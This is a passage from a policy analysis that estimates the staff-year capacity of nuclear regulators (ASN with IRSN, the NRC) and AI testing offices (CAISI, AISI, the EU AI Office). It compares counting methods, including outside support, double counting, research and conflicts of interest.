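ASN's 541 staff are easy to count, but IRSN's share is harder. IRSN spent 52.6 percent of its budget on technical support and public service in 2021, according to Nuclear Engineering International. If its 1,725 employees divided their time in the same proportion, they spent about 907 staff-years on this work.

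This figure is an upper bound because it also covers IRSN's advice to ministries and its other public tasks. IRSN's director general, Niel, estimated ASN's share at 25 to 30 percent. Applied to the 1,789 employees in 2024, that share gives 447 to 537 staff-years, which is much closer to the 422 that ASN reported.

| Method | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll only | 541 | 541 |
| Reported staff-years | 541 + 422 | 963 |
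| Niel's estimate | 541 + 25–30% of 1,789 | 988–1,078 |
| Share of budget | 541 + 52.6% of 1,725 | 1,448 |
| Whole organizations | 541 + 1,789 | 2,330 |

The most plausible range for capacity is about 960 to 1,080. Counting only payroll leaves out more than 40 percent of that capacity. Adding the two organizations together gives a total more than double that capacity, and using the budget share gives a total about 50 percent too high.

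Counting shared employees twice makes a smaller difference. If all 57 people on loan to ASN (55 a year earlier) had come from IRSN, and IRSN had also counted their time as support, correcting for this would reduce the total from 963 to 906. The true error is smaller, because ASN also borrowed staff from the Atomic Energy Commission, the radioactive waste agency and the fire service.

The merger exposes a flaw in the formula, which counts every employee of the regulator in full, including researchers and people who monitor the environment. ASNR had 2,126 staff at the end of 2025, and because all of them now count as the regulator's own, its capacity would appear to have doubled since 2024. The remedy is to split the regulator's own staff by type of work, as with outside support staff. ASNR would then have one line for reviews and inspections, which should be close to the combined figure from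 before the merger, and a separate line for research.

### The NRC

By the earlier estimates, the NRC has about $32 million for outside work on reactor research and the licensing of new reactors in 2025. At $400,000 per staff-year, that would pay for 80 staff-years. Adding the NRC's own 2,809 staff-years gives about 2,890.

That is a low figure, since it leaves out outside work on operating reactors, nuclear materials and waste. A high figure comes from assuming that every dollar the NRC did not spend on its own staff went to outside experts. At $235,000 per employee, salaries took about $660 million of the $983 million total. The other $323 million would pay for 808 staff-years of outside work, bringing the total to about 3,620 staff-years. The real number must be lower, because the NRC also has to pay for offices, travel and computer systems.

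The laboratory agreements of 2009, worth $365 million over their whole terms, suggest a figure between the two. If they ran for three years on average, the NRC was spending about $120 million a year, enough for roughly 300 staff-years at the same price. Laboratory time was presumably cheaper then, so the money may have bought more.

Counting outside support narrows the gap between the NRC and ASN, because even the high estimate of the NRC's outside support adds less than a third to its own staff. The NRC was 5.2 times ASN's size by payroll staff alone, but only 3 to 3.8 times its size when the reported staff-years from IRSN are included.

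### CAISI

Even the size of CAISI's own staff is a guess. The earlier estimates, based on its budget and on Transformer's comparison with the British institute, range from 30 to 64.

The contribution of the ten national laboratories on CAISI's taskforce is harder to count, because neither CAISI nor the Energy Department has published how many hours they give. If each laboratory named two representatives, as Pacific Northwest did, the 20 representatives would add two staff-years if they spent a tenth of their time on the taskforce, or 20 if they worked on it full time. Other specialists may help when a test requires their expertise, but nobody outside the government can tell how often.

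Counting the laboratories' whole workforces would make no sense, because the 40,000 scientists and engineers at the Energy Department's laboratories include people who study particle physics, batteries and the climate. Even 1 percent of their time would be 400 staff-years, more than six times CAISI's highest plausible headcount, so a small change in the assumed share would determine the result of the comparison.

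CAISI can draw on more expertise than its headcount reflects. For a question about nuclear weapons, an afternoon with the right person at Los Alamos could be more useful than months of work by CAISI's staff. But staff-years are a poor measure of that kind of help, and CAISI can't be sure of getting it.

### Experts with more than one client

Several regulators can count the same expert. The IAEA lists the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which has 260 staff in nuclear safety and security, as a support organization for all European regulators. If each of the 27 EU countries added those 260 people to its own total, the combined total would show them as more than 7,000. The 55 staff of the British engineering unit could also be counted twice, because the unit supported both the civil nuclear regulator and the defense one.

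An analyst can prevent double counting by making sure that the shares of one person's time never add up to more than 100 percent across all clients. A KINS engineer on loan to the Emirates for a year would count there and not in South Korea. Subcontractors can also be counted twice, because support organizations often hire outside specialists. A university team, for example, could appear both in the support organization's figures and under its own name.

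Results shared by another organization should not add to a regulator's count of staff-years. CAISI and the British institute have agreed to share research and model testing. If the British institute tests a model and sends CAISI its findings, CAISI learns something, which is a good reason to cooperate. But it gains no staff-years, because it could not send those testers to another model.

### Research and sudden demand

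The choice of whether to count research affects the comparison more than any of these corrections. IRSN spent 39.1 percent of its budget on research, equivalent to about 670 staff-years if staff time was divided in the same proportions as spending. Adding all of it would bring French capacity in 2024 to roughly 1,640. The NRC's figure already includes the staff of its research office, so a comparison that leaves out IRSN's research favors the NRC.

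There are good arguments for and against counting research as part of a regulator's capacity. Research trains the people who later review applications, and a regulator without it may not recognize a new kind of problem. But a scientist halfway through a three-year experiment can't review a pump failure this week, and some of IRSN's research had little to do with ASN's decisions. Listing research and casework separately works better than applying a fixed discount to research, because readers can then add the two together or not, depending on their question. Treating both regulators the same way matters most.

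Average staff-years also don't show how quickly help can arrive. Fifty staff-years could mean 50 people working all year or 600 people working for one month. After an accident, or in the 30 days the US government may get to test a new model, having 600 people for a month would be far more useful, but few regulators could get that many.

How quickly a regulator can get outside experts depends mostly on the contract. German states have a standing claim on TÜV engineers, and the NRC can order new tasks under its broad agreements, but CAISI has to ask for help. A comparison could show this by including the number of experts a regulator could put to work within, say, two weeks. For most AI testers, that figure might be more useful than the yearly average.

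### Support that a regulator can't use

Some experts who are nominally available to a regulator have a conflict of interest in the case at hand. There is no evidence for counting them at half weight or at any other particular discount. A laboratory that helped design a reactor cannot serve as an independent reviewer of that reactor, but it may be perfectly suitable for reviewing another.

It is better to calculate capacity for a specific question and leave out everyone who could not work on it. The waste regulator BASE might count GRS in full for a study of foreign reactors, but not at all for reviewing an analysis that GRS wrote for BGE. If CAISI had to test a model from a company that works with the national laboratories, it might have to leave out most of them, unless it decided that the need for their knowledge outweighed the conflict of interest.

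A regulator can also buy more advice than it can use. In 2020 ASN had a six-person office in charge of expert appraisals, research, quality and relations with IRSN. By 2024 IRSN was providing 422 staff-years of support. The office was too small to judge all that work alone, but engineers in ASN's technical departments also read IRSN's reports and prepared the decisions.

Any cap on how much outside support counts would be arbitrary. The IAEA sets no ratio, such as three outside staff-years for every qualified employee. A cap would also penalize South Korea, where KINS is several times the size of the commission, without any evidence that South Korean oversight is worse.

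Japan before Fukushima shows why combined staff totals can mislead. NISA had 370 nuclear staff and JNES had 400, for a total of 770, not far below the French figure for 2024. Yet NISA had known of the tsunami danger for years without making TEPCO act. Comparisons need to assess core competence and independence separately from staff numbers, based on what the regulator did with the advice it received.

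### One number or several

A single adjusted figure is attractive because legislators want to know whether a regulator is bigger or smaller than its counterparts, and they will compare payrolls if analysts don't give them an adjusted number. For France, a single figure would do little harm because the two best estimates are close.

For most other bodies, a single capacity figure would hide too much. Two regulators could both have a capacity of 1,000 while one employed everyone directly and the other bought half its work under contracts that end next year. A budget cut would affect them very differently. An index that gave own staff full weight and purchased support, say, 70 percent would hide this difference in weights that nobody has a good basis for choosing.

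It is better to show each class separately and give a range for the total of own staff, dedicated support and purchased support. Access on request should appear beside the total but never be included in it, because the regulator can't rely on such access.

| Staff-years | Own staff | Dedicated support | Purchased support | Total | Access on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASN, 2024 | 541 | 422–537 | about 2 | 965–1,080 | not estimated |
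| NRC, 2025 | 2,809 | included in purchased support | 80–808 | 2,889–3,617 | not estimated |
| CAISI, 2026 | 30–64 | none known | not published | at least 30–64 | ten national laboratories |
| AISI, 2026 | more than 100, technical staff only | none known | not published | more than 100 | other government bodies |
| EU AI Office, safety unit, 2026 | about 40 | none | about 18 | about 58 | Joint Research Centre |

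Dividing the 350,000 euros ASN spent on other advisers by 200,000 euros per staff-year gives its purchased support. The EU figure is much less certain because it assumes that the 45 staff-years in the AI Office's 9-million-euro tender are spread over three years and that each of the 60 panel members works ten days a year. On that assumption, the panel adds fewer than three staff-years, so its value depends on the quality of its advice rather than the amount.

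The empty cells are also useful because they show what the public doesn't know. The Regulatory Review's *Let Light Shine on Government's True Size* (2019) proposed a national commission, led by Light, to build a data system on everyone who works for the federal government, directly or indirectly. A regulator or testing office could publish figures on its own outside support much sooner. ASN already published the staff-years and cost of IRSN's support each year, which was enough for the French calculation.

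### How the method changes the gap between AI and nuclear oversight

AI testing offices are smaller than nuclear regulators, as people who want more money for AI oversight often point out. How much smaller depends almost entirely on the counting method.

| Method | NRC | CAISI | NRC staff for each CAISI staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll only | 2,809 | 30–64 | 44–94 |
| Own staff and purchased support | 2,889–3,617 | 30–64 | 45–121 |
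| Review of new reactors or AI models only | about 152 | 30–64 | 2–5 |
| All Energy Department laboratory staff added | about 42,800 | about 40,000 | about 1 |

The last row is worthless as a comparison because it counts the same 40,000 people for both. But it shows how easily someone could argue that American AI oversight needs no more staff because the laboratories already exist.

The row on new reactors and models deserves more attention because reviewing a reactor design before construction is the nuclear task most similar to testing a model before release. In 2025 the NRC used 139 of its own staff-years to license new reactors and paid for perhaps 13 more from outside. Most of its other employees inspect operating plants, regulate radioactive materials, do research or run the agency, and CAISI has no comparable duties for AI. The comparison still somewhat favors CAISI, because it counts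 all of CAISI's staff, including people who write standards, but leaves out the NRC's managers, lawyers and researchers.

A gap of two to five is much smaller than one of 94, but it doesn't mean that CAISI is nearly big enough. The NRC expects to review seven applications for advanced reactors in 2027, and each review can take a year or more. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, often with only weeks for each. The NRC can also keep a reactor from opening until the applicant answers its questions, while a developer can release a model before CAISI has finished evaluating it.

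Counting outside support can also widen the gap between regulators. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and ASN employed a little over five times as many people. Including IRSN's support brings French nuclear capacity to nearly ten times AISI's, because AISI has no known support organization of similar size. Counting AISI's contractors would narrow the gap, but AISI has not published how much work they do.
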